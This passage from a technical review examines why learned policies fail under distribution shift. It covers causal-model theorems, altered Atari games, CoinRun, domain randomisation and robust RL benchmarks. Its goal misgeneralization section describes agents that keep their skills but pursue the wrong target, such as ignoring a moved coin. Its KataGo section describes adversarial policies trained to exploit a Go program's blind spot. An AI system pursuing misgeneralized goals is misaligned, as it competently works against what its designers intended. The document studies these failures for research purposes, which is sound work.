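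A designer who hasn't thought of a burst pipe can't give it a probability, but can still estimate how often *something* unlisted makes a delivery run long. If that happens with probability $\varepsilon$, a robot without the spare battery averages $100(1-\varepsilon)$, so the spare is worth carrying when $\varepsilon$ is above 2%. The company might be able to tell from its records whether it is. This works because a spare battery helps with many different surprises. Such an estimate is much less useful when the right response depends on what the surprise is, or when the surprise is so rare that the records contain no examples.

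Another reply is that large neural networks trained on very broad data will generalise far enough. Lehman and colleagues accept that scale has been extremely powerful and that the failures of current models keep changing, but they object that nothing guarantees sensible behaviour far from the training data. They imagine a network that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by cap size and thickness. The network will classify a new species as edible if its measurements fall among those of edible mushrooms, but a sensible agent would leave it alone because it is new.

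The example holds for a network whose only inputs are two measurements. But if a model is trained on much of what people have written, its training text also includes the advice not to eat unfamiliar mushrooms, and it may apply that advice. So the objection doesn't show that broad training fails in practice, only that it isn't guaranteed to handle changes nobody anticipated. Only tests can show how well it generalizes, such as moving a driving system to another country without retraining it.

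### What an agent must know to handle many changes

However, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret across a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, it can be used to predict the results of interventions, such as deliberately wetting the ramp.

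The shifts in the theorem are local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables. Examples are holding it at one value or reversing it. The agent must also handle mixtures, in which chance decides between several interventions. The proof makes these further assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff. Classifying an image meets this condition, but steering a robot usually doesn't.
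- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves. If one decision were always best, the agent would not need to know anything.
- The analyst knows the payoffs and the list of variables, and the agent knows which intervention has taken place.
- The environment is not one of a negligible set of finely tuned exceptions, such as those in which two effects cancel exactly.

Suppose the agent's expected payoff is within $\delta$ of the best possible under every such shift. An analyst who sees only the agent's policies can then work out a causal model $P'$ that satisfies

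$$|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

for every variable $v_i$ and every setting $\mathrm{pa}_i$ of its direct causes. The error bound $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. With any regret at all, the analyst may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies for these shifts.

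### How a choice between two bets reveals a probability

Suppose the robot earns 100 for taking a dry ramp, nothing for taking a wet one, and always 65 for taking the corridor. It has to choose a route before it can see the ramp. When it rains, the ramp is wet with some probability $w$, which the analyst doesn't know.

The analyst sets up a lottery. With probability $q$ it will rain, and otherwise somebody will dry the ramp. The robot knows $q$. The ramp is then worth

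$$100(1 - qw),$$

so an optimal robot takes the ramp when $q$ is small and switches to the corridor when $qw$ reaches 0.35. If the analyst raises $q$ gradually and the robot switches at $q = 0.5$, then $w$ must be 0.7. The robot never reported a probability, but it could not have switched at the right point for every lottery unless its policy reflected the true one.

The analyst now holds the weather dry. The robot prefers the ramp in dry weather, so the lottery's alternative must be somebody wetting it. The ramp is then worth $100q(1-w_0)$, where $w_0$ is the chance that it is wet without rain. If the robot switches at $q = 0.72$, $w_0$ is about 0.1. The chance of a wet ramp is 0.7 when it rains, so rain must affect the ramp. If the two had merely tended to occur together, making it rain would not have changed that chance. A third lottery, with the weather left alone, gives the overall chance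 of a wet ramp. If that is 0.25, it must rain a quarter of the time, because 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25. The full proof works backwards in this way from the payoff to its causes, then to their causes.

Regret makes the switching point less precise. If the robot may lose up to 5 points, it can switch anywhere between $q = 0.43$ and $q = 0.57$, and the analyst learns only that $w$ is between about 0.61 and 0.82. If the robot may lose only 1 point, the range for $w$ narrows to 0.68–0.72. If it may lose 35, it could take the corridor in every lottery in the first set, and the analyst would learn nothing about $w$.

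### How much the theorem establishes

The agent has "learned" the causal model only in the sense that its policies for all the shifts, taken together, determine that model. The agent need not store the model or reason with it. The theorem also doesn't specify how the agent arrives at its policies. The agent could collect data after each change and retrain, as Holland wanted, and some of the causal knowledge would then come from the new data.

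Some of the restrictions look removable. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as robots. Extracting the causal model from an agent is less practical, because the known procedure needs unlimited exact queries to the agent (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) considers agents that don't know which shift has occurred. Its planner maintains and updates probabilities over both the possible shifts and the states.

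A more serious limit for brittleness is that the shifts only alter variables in a fixed set. Richens and Everitt note that interventions don't naturally represent a change in the set itself. An agent with a perfect causal model of rain and wet ramps has no variable for landslides. The theorem therefore covers unfamiliar values and combinations of familiar variables, which may well include most of the changes a deployed system meets, but it doesn't cover Dietterich's unknown unknowns.

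### New goals and new environments

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked a related question about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. They considered goals made up of a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, and agents whose chance of reaching any such goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. From such an agent's policy, an analyst can estimate every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

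$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

For a ramp with a success rate of 0.9 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.14 when $n$ is 11 and 0.045 when $n$ is 101.

The proof again uses a switch between bets. With its first action, the agent bets either that at most $k$ of its next ten crossings will succeed or that more than $k$ will, and then it has to make the crossings. At a success rate of 0.9, "more than $k$" is the better bet up to $k = 8$, and "at most $k$" is better at $k = 9$. The switch at nine out of ten gives a rough estimate of the success rate.

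Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Later work weakened the assumptions. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumed low regret only on average, but stressed that an agent needs to make only the distinctions that its tasks test.

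An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes is an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent is optimal at every immediate goal, its policy cannot be used to bound any of the environment's transition probabilities.

The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities never change, so an agent's accurate model of the ramp becomes inaccurate as soon as somebody polishes the ramp. Handling new environments takes more knowledge than handling new goals. Suppose a caretaker puts out a sign whenever the ramp is wet. An agent could reach any goal in the building knowing only that signs and wet ramps occur together. But if somebody starts moving the signs, the agent needs to know which causes which.

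### What a special-purpose policy can leave out

A special-purpose policy, which has one goal in one environment, can be optimal with very little knowledge of that environment. In the original delivery problem, taking the ramp is optimal at any success rate above 65%, so the policy contains only one yes-or-no fact about the ramp, which is whether its success rate is above that threshold. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) generalises this by showing that an optimal policy for one reward contains $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. For ten states and two actions, the policy contains 10 bits, whereas a full description of the environment would need 180 separate transition probabilities.

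The caretaker's sign shows how the missing knowledge can hurt the robot's performance. Suppose the robot can see the sign and whether it is raining. If it rains a quarter of the time and the wetness figures above hold, the best policy is to take the corridor when the sign is out and the ramp otherwise, which averages 91.25. Training gives the robot no reason to learn about rain, because it can choose the best route from the sign alone.

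Then the caretaker goes on holiday and no signs appear. The robot takes the ramp every time and averages 75. A robot that knew how rain affects the ramp would take the corridor in the rain and average 83.75. The trained policy's regret is therefore 8.75. More training in the original building would not necessarily have reduced it, because the policy was already optimal there.

This doesn't mean that every special-purpose policy is brittle. A policy without the causal knowledge must have high regret under at least one of the very large family of shifts the theorem covers, but the theorem doesn't identify that shift or give its probability. If the ramp's success rate always stays between 70% and 95%, a robot that always takes the ramp will have no regret.

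## Experiments that change the environment of policies trained for one task

Richens and Everitt's theorem guarantees that some shift will hurt a policy that lacks causal knowledge of its environment, but it doesn't identify the shift. Experimenters look for such shifts by training a policy on a game, altering the game and comparing the scores. Games are convenient because a researcher can alter one detail and leave everything else alone. In most of these experiments the policy stops learning before the test, so the scores measure the initial drop in performance, which the classifier-system experiments mostly left out.

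### Altered Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained policies on the standard game with A3C, then a leading method of reinforcement learning, and tested them on altered versions. One version placed the paddle a few pixels higher. Another had a wall in the middle of the screen, so the player had to aim around it. In a third, the target bricks reappeared somewhere else after each hit.

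For comparison they used their own system, the Schema Network, which doesn't store a policy. It learns small if-then rules about objects, for instance how a ball moves after it touches the paddle. To act, it picks a reward that looks reachable and works backwards through the rules to find actions that lead there. The alterations left those rules intact, so the system could keep planning with them. The average scores were:

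| Version | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object data | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher paddle | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Moving target | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |

The paper gives no A3C score for the standard game, so we can't calculate how far the policies' scores fell. The Schema Network's results show that much higher scores were attainable. With the higher paddle, even the A3C policy that received object data scored at least 30 points below what was attainable. But some of that gap may have existed before the change, because the A3C policies trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later became usual, and a weak policy would score badly on any version.

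Another of their tests provides stronger evidence, because both systems trained until they stopped improving. Hitting a brick in any of six colours earned a point, and hitting one in either of two other colours lost a point. The penalty bricks appeared in random places during training but filled one half of the wall in the test. The Schema Network aimed for the good half and averaged 5.8. A3C showed no preference for either half and averaged 1.6 with object data and −3.8 without. It never learned to aim, probably because aiming helped little when the two kinds of brick were mixed together.

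### The same game in 2025

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, supplied the missing home scores. Their tool, HackAtari, alters Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. They took policies that had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, made by six methods, and tested them on 17 games with one to four alterations each. Each cell below gives the score before and after the change for three of the methods:

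| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout, all bricks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Pong, opponent freezes after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Space Invaders, shields move one pixel | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
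| Star Gunner, flying enemies stay still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

A red paddle works like any other paddle, so the best attainable Breakout score stays the same, and all 387 points that the PPO policy lost are regret. More generally, if a change makes a game no harder, the best attainable score cannot fall, so regret is at least as large as the drop in score. Establishing this does not require retraining an agent.

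Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people to check that their changes did not make the games harder. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. Scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games tested. They were slightly lower on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and clearly lower on Ms. Pac-Man, where it rearranged the maze. This may not be a fair comparison between people and policies, though.

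The policies were frozen, but people could keep learning while they played the altered version, so practice alone may have raised some of the human scores.

The Pong result has the clearest explanation. The computer opponent moves its paddle towards the ball's height, so the paddle's position indicates the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues cite earlier work which found that policies use this cue. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the policy highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the policy appeared to be following the ball. The altered game removes the cue by keeping the opponent still while the ball travels towards the player. Policies that had won by 18 or 19 points in the original game lost by 15 in the altered one.

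In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. Stopping the cars makes crossing trivial, yet most policies almost stopped scoring. They had trained only with moving traffic, so they had never encountered a row of parked cars. But the results don't follow a simple pattern. In a version that stops the cars at the edge, the PPO policy's score rose from 31 to 39 and IMPALA's fell from 33 to 11, the reverse of what happened in the version with stopped cars described above.

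Many policies kept working or improved. Red bricks did not hurt the PPO policy's performance. Holding the enemies still in Star Gunner quadrupled the DQN policy's score but cut the PPO policy's by 85%. IMPALA still scored above expert human level on average across the altered games, although it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. Blüml and colleagues suspect that IMPALA's way of collecting data and updating the policy helped, but they did not test this.

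They also tested policies that receive a list of objects instead of raw pixels. Colour changes barely affected these policies, but most gameplay changes still caused large losses. The best, built from decision trees, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. This agrees with the 2017 result, where object data helped A3C with the higher paddle but not with the wall or the moving target.

### Memorised levels

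An Atari game unfolds in much the same way every time, so a policy can score well by memorising what to do. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to separate memory from skill. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. A program generates as many levels as the researcher wants. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of different sizes, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. With the larger of their two main networks, the agents solved the following shares:

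| Levels in the training set | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The baseline is the last row, where an agent trained on unlimited levels solved 98.3% of new ones, so the new levels were no harder than the old. About 32 of the 33 points that the 100-level agent lost are therefore regret. The table is also good evidence that learned policies are not always brittle, since training on 16,000 levels closed the gap almost completely.

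The number of training levels needed depends on the game and the network. Agents with a smaller network solved only 90% of new CoinRun levels, even when trained on unlimited levels. In a maze game, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the difference didn't fall below one percentage point until they trained on 64,000 mazes.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to the 16 games of the Procgen collection. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on those levels and on new ones. In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels. The researchers think a mixture of easy and hard levels acts as a curriculum. In those games, preparing for variety did not reduce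 performance in the familiar environment, whereas the robust rules for bridges and bus engines gave up some performance when the estimates were right.

In another experiment, the Procgen researchers trained agents on levels in a fixed order. Every attempt began on the same level, moved to the next after each success and ended at the first failure. In most games, the agents became competent at the early levels. When the researchers shuffled the order, scores collapsed, showing that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general. Atari training resembles the fixed-order experiment. Researchers, including Blüml and colleagues, commonly make the console repeat the previous action at random as a precaution, but the Procgen researchers consider this a superficial remedy because the agent still encounters nearly identical states.

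### Lost and misdirected competence

Training on more levels helps only if the levels vary in the feature that later changes. CoinRun can generate many levels, but it always puts the coin at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

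The CoinRun agent kept its competence but used it to reach the wrong place, whereas an agent that had lost its competence would have got stuck or died. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of competence, because an agent without its skills can only cause accidents, while a skilled one can work steadily towards a bad outcome. It may also be harder to notice. For example, a delivery robot that had only served customers at the end of a corridor might drive there smoothly, past the person waiting at the first door.

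Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test. Let $\tau$ be a record of what the policy did. The test compares two explanations of it:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first sum runs over possible goals $R$, and the second runs over fixed rules of behaviour $d$ that need not serve any goal. The weights $\eta$ give the plausibility of each goal or rule beforehand. If the policy earns little reward but $p_{\text{agent}}$ is larger on average, its competence is misdirected. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. For larger environments the sums are impractical to compute, and choosing the weights is hard, so in CoinRun the diagnosis relies on watching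 what the agent does.

The raw score can hide the problem, because an agent heading for the end of the level often meets the coin on the way. In a follow-up paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

This happened because reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training distinguished them. Langosco and colleagues then examined what the agent had learned instead. Their training method, PPO, trains a policy together with a "critic", which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable,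 the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept running through the wall each of the 114 times it got there. Apparently, the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

The agent went for the coin much more reliably when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept heading for the corner after the cheese moved. Widening the area where the cheese could appear during training helped, but this agent needed more variety than the coin agent and kept using location as a guide until the area was quite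 large.

It isn't always clear that the agent has made a mistake. In another maze, the agent was trained with a yellow line as the reward. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had shown whether colour or shape mattered. The agent's regret is therefore undefined until the designer specifies which object now earns the reward.

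A goal that was useful during training can also mislead an agent when the environment changes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game where keys open chests and only chests earn rewards. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It also occasionally tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

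HackAtari appears to contain a more recent case. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, the PPO policy's score fell from 13,525 to 0. The drop overstates the regret, because the policy could no longer earn points by punching monkeys. But the path to the baby was now safe, and reaching it still earned points. Blüml and colleagues write that the agents put killing enemies ahead of the rescue.

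### Opponents trained to beat a Go program

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the change themselves, but an opponent can search for the most damaging one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches ahead through a number of positions, called visits, and more visits make it stronger.

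Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an adversary to play against it, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. When the adversary searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it had no access to the network's weights. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

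The researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary against the patched program. This adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured the ring. It won 95.7% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, the unpatched program still lost 72% of games to the adversary.

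Human amateurs can beat this adversary, because it plays Go badly apart from its one attack. A near-perfect record against it was therefore attainable, so almost all of KataGo's losses count as regret. The failure was a loss of competence in a very small region of the game. KataGo misjudged the safety of ring-shaped groups but remained superhuman against ordinary opponents. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

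### Whether the defences work

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the attack. This worked against the original adversary, which lost 94.1% of its games to a May 2023 network even when the network played without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

New adversaries could still beat KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retrained the attacker against KataGo's December 2023 network. The retrained attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536 visits, the latter figure coming from the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*. The developer then added positions from this attack to the training. Against the May 2024 network, another retrained attacker won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.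 Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and the rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

Tseng and colleagues next ran nine rounds of training. In each, they trained the defender against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved defender. This made KataGo harder to beat at high search settings, but it was still vulnerable to new attackers. The final defender lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. The last round's attacker, which it had not trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

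Their third defence tested whether the weakness came from convolutional networks, which most strong Go programs use. These networks build up a picture of the board from small local patches, and KataGo's developer had suggested that they might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against the new program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, so convolution cannot be the whole cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines the two designs, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable.

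They now suspect that self-play caused the weakness, because a program that plays only against itself may rarely reach the positions it misjudges. That seems plausible for the original weakness, but it cannot explain why the weakness survived training on such positions. The successful attacks were mostly variations on the same ring, differing in its size and the stones inside it. People find all of these variations about equally easy to handle, whereas KataGo seems to have learned to handle them one at a time.

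The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't establish how later versions would perform. They also measure something close to KataGo's worst-case performance, since the attacker could play unlimited games against a frozen copy of the program.

### How the choice of changes affects the results

Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 alterations for their human study because most policies did badly on them and the researchers expected people to cope. That is a sensible way to show that such failures exist, but it cannot show how common they are. Even a random sample of HackAtari's 224 or more alterations would only represent changes that somebody thought of and could make by editing the console's memory. Nobody knows whether the changes a working robot meets are more like red bricks, which did little harm, or a red paddle, which did more. Games also restart after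 every failure, so the scores don't measure lasting damage.

Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, argue that most tests use only mild shifts from the training conditions. They want games whose rules change without warning, such as a chess game in which the rook starts to move like a bishop. Such a change would be closer to an event that nobody had listed in advance. A player who noticed the new move could still use everything else they knew about chess, so a collapse would be evidence that the policy is brittle.

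Their harder proposal is to train an agent on variants of chess and then have it play poker after five to ten demonstration games. A low score would be weak evidence of brittleness, since no policy made for chess could contain the rules of poker and much of the regret would be unavoidable. Developers can also train for any published set of rule changes, a risk that Blüml and colleagues acknowledge for HackAtari.

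## Experiments on training and adaptation methods meant to prevent failure

Cobbe and colleagues almost eliminated the drop in performance on new CoinRun levels by training agents on thousands of levels, but the same program generated the old and new levels, and no program generates the real world's variations. Engineers who want a policy to work outside its training environment have tried varying the simulator, training against an adversary, letting the policy adapt during use, and having the system monitor for changes. These methods depend to different degrees on someone foreseeing the change.

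### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation means training a policy in many randomly varied simulations so that the real environment resembles one of them. The designer chooses which properties to vary, such as friction and weight, and sets a range for each. At the start of every training episode, the simulator draws a value from each range. Training then looks for the policy that does best on average over the whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of simulated environments:

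$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}}\,\big[J(\pi, p)\big],$$

where $J(\pi,p)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $p$.

Suppose the delivery robot trains on ramps whose success rates are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9, and it can't tell which ramp it is on. The ramp is worth 70 on average and the corridor 65, so the robot learns to take the ramp. If a cautious designer lowers the bottom of the range to 0.3, the ramp's average value falls to 60 and the robot learns to take the corridor. The real, unpolished ramp is worth 90, so the robot earns 25 points less per delivery by taking the corridor.

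The best-known use of the method is OpenAI's robot hand, which learned to manipulate a Rubik's cube entirely in simulation. OpenAI's researchers had spent months adjusting the ranges by hand for an earlier project. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), they describe a procedure that sets the ranges automatically:

1. Start with every property fixed at one value, based on measurements of the real robot.
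2. Pick a property at random and set it to the top or bottom of its current range. Draw the other properties at random.
3. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches.
4. After enough runs, average the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, widen that end of the range by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, narrow it.
5. Throughout, keep training the policy on environments drawn from the current ranges.

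The researchers compared the two approaches on a simpler task, turning a block to one orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 goals. The average numbers of goals were:

| Ranges used in training | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

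The simulated scores did not predict the differences on the real hand. Each real score comes from only ten trials, but the gap between 2.7 and 32.0 is far too large to be due to chance. The longest-trained policy also trained on ranges that were, on average, at least twice as wide as the hand-set ones.

A policy from the earlier project provided an unplanned test of brittleness. It had averaged 18.8 goals on the real hand, but averaged 4.0 when the researchers ran it again after changes to the robot and the simulation. Its performance fell because its randomisation had been tuned for one particular set-up.

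Randomisation mattered even more for the network that located the cube from camera images. Without it, the network's average error in the cube's orientation was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones, the latter about what random guessing would give. With it, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8° respectively.

The Rubik's cube was much harder than the block. A full solution took 43 successful moves, and the best policy solved the cube in two of ten trials. That policy relied on sensors inside the cube to measure how far each face had turned. With cameras alone, it never completed a full solution. Training had taken the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience. The hand also kept working to some extent when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, but they did not measure how much its performance dropped.

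### Randomisation on current robots

Transfer from simulation to reality has improved since 2019. In *DexSim2Real* (2026), a robot trained with ordinary domain randomisation succeeded at picking up and placing objects 93.2% of the time in simulation and 71.5% in reality. Automatic randomisation raised the real-world success rate to 78.2%. The project's own method, in which a large pretrained model helps choose the variations, did best at 92.3%.

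*Zero-HLM* (2026) tested a humanoid robot that walks to a table and moves objects. One version of its policy learned from 100 demonstrations on the real robot, and another from 800 simulated ones that covered a wider range of situations. When the experimenters changed the robot's starting point, the table's location or the objects and goals, the real-data policy succeeded in 23% of trials and the simulation-trained policy in 69%. In the standard arrangement, training on 100 simulated demonstrations worked about as well as training on 100 real ones. Simulation's advantage is that it makes additional, more varied demonstrations easier to produce.

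The benefit depends on the kind of variety, though. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying the camera's position and the table's height helped much more than varying the background, lighting or clutter. The amount of variety also matters. In *AffordSim* (2026), a robot had to put a banana on a plate, with objects placed within a 10 cm window. As the training window grew from 10 to 15 to 20 cm, the best policy's success rate rose from 30% to 40% to 50%, then fell back to 40% at 30 cm. This is weak evidence alone, because each setting had only ten trials, so each step is a difference of one success, and the wider windows also came with more demonstrations. But *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulation, where narrow randomisation often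 helped and widening it could reduce the gain, because the learning problem gets harder and the policy gets less practice in each part of the range.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, criticise the usual procedure because it shows the policy only one variation per episode. They instead simulate a set of as few as ten variations in parallel, so that the policy learns actions that suit several possible outcomes. A real robot trained this way could catch objects without real-world practice.

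### Training against an adversary

Averages can hide bad cases. Robust reinforcement learning replaces the average with a minimum:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; J(\pi, p).$$

This is the objective behind the robust Bellman equation, but a walking robot has far too many states for a table of values. Neural networks have to approximate both the policy and the worst case. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a method from 2017, a second network plays the part of nature:

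1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the policy to earn as much reward as it can despite the disturbances.
2. Hold the policy fixed and train the adversary, which earns whatever the policy loses. On a one-legged hopping robot, for instance, the adversary chooses how to push the foot, up to a limit of a few newtons.
3. Repeat.

A later method, M2TD3, is closer to dynamic programming. It learns to estimate the value of each action in each state for a given friction and weight. The adversary picks the friction and weight to lower this estimate, and the policy picks the action to raise it.

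Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, tested these methods on five simulated robots, changing three properties of each, such as the friction of the ground and the weight of the torso. In the table, 0 is the score of an ordinary method trained without variation, and 1 is the score of M2TD3:

| Training | Worst environment | Average over environments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
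| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |

RARL improved worst-case performance but did worse than ordinary training on average. Domain randomisation is not designed to improve the worst case, yet it achieved half of M2TD3's worst-case improvement and clearly beat M2TD3 on average. Results varied a lot from run to run, especially for the humanoid, so the worst-case ranking is uncertain.

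RARL looks even worse in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), where its worst-case scores on a four-legged robot and a cheetah-like one were far below those of domain randomisation. But that comparison ran RARL on an older learning algorithm, whereas Zouitine and colleagues used the same algorithm for all their methods, so their test is fairer.

### Whether robust methods beat ordinary training

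*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 60 tasks in which an experimenter can disturb what the agent observes, what it does or how the environment responds. The performance of ordinary methods fell quickly as the disturbances grew, particularly when training had not included any. A method designed to be robust also did significantly worse when gravity and wind kept changing. Gu and colleagues tested ordinary and robust methods on different tasks, so their results don't show which kind is better.

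The most useful comparison is the main experiment in RobustRLlib. Chen and colleagues trained policies with 14 robust and 6 ordinary methods, then froze the policies and tested them under 220 altered conditions. They scored each policy on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for the task. They did not compute the best attainable scores, so the results do not show regret directly. But two policies tested in the same environment have the same best attainable score, so any difference between their scores is also a difference in regret.

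The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher on average under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the strongest. Some of that lead came from better underlying algorithms. When Chen and colleagues compared each method with the ordinary algorithm it was built on, the average gain was 6.6 points for methods that disturb the simulator and 5.5 points for methods that train by trial and error but change the learning procedure or the observations. The second figure may be too high, because two of the three methods behind it trained for about 5 million steps and their ordinary counterpart for 2 million. Robust methods that learned from a fixed set of recorded data gained 0 to 3.8 points.

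Robust training beats ordinary training by a modest amount but does not prevent large losses. When several changes acted together, the strongest methods that learn by trial and error and the strongest that learn from recorded data all fell below half of their normal scores.

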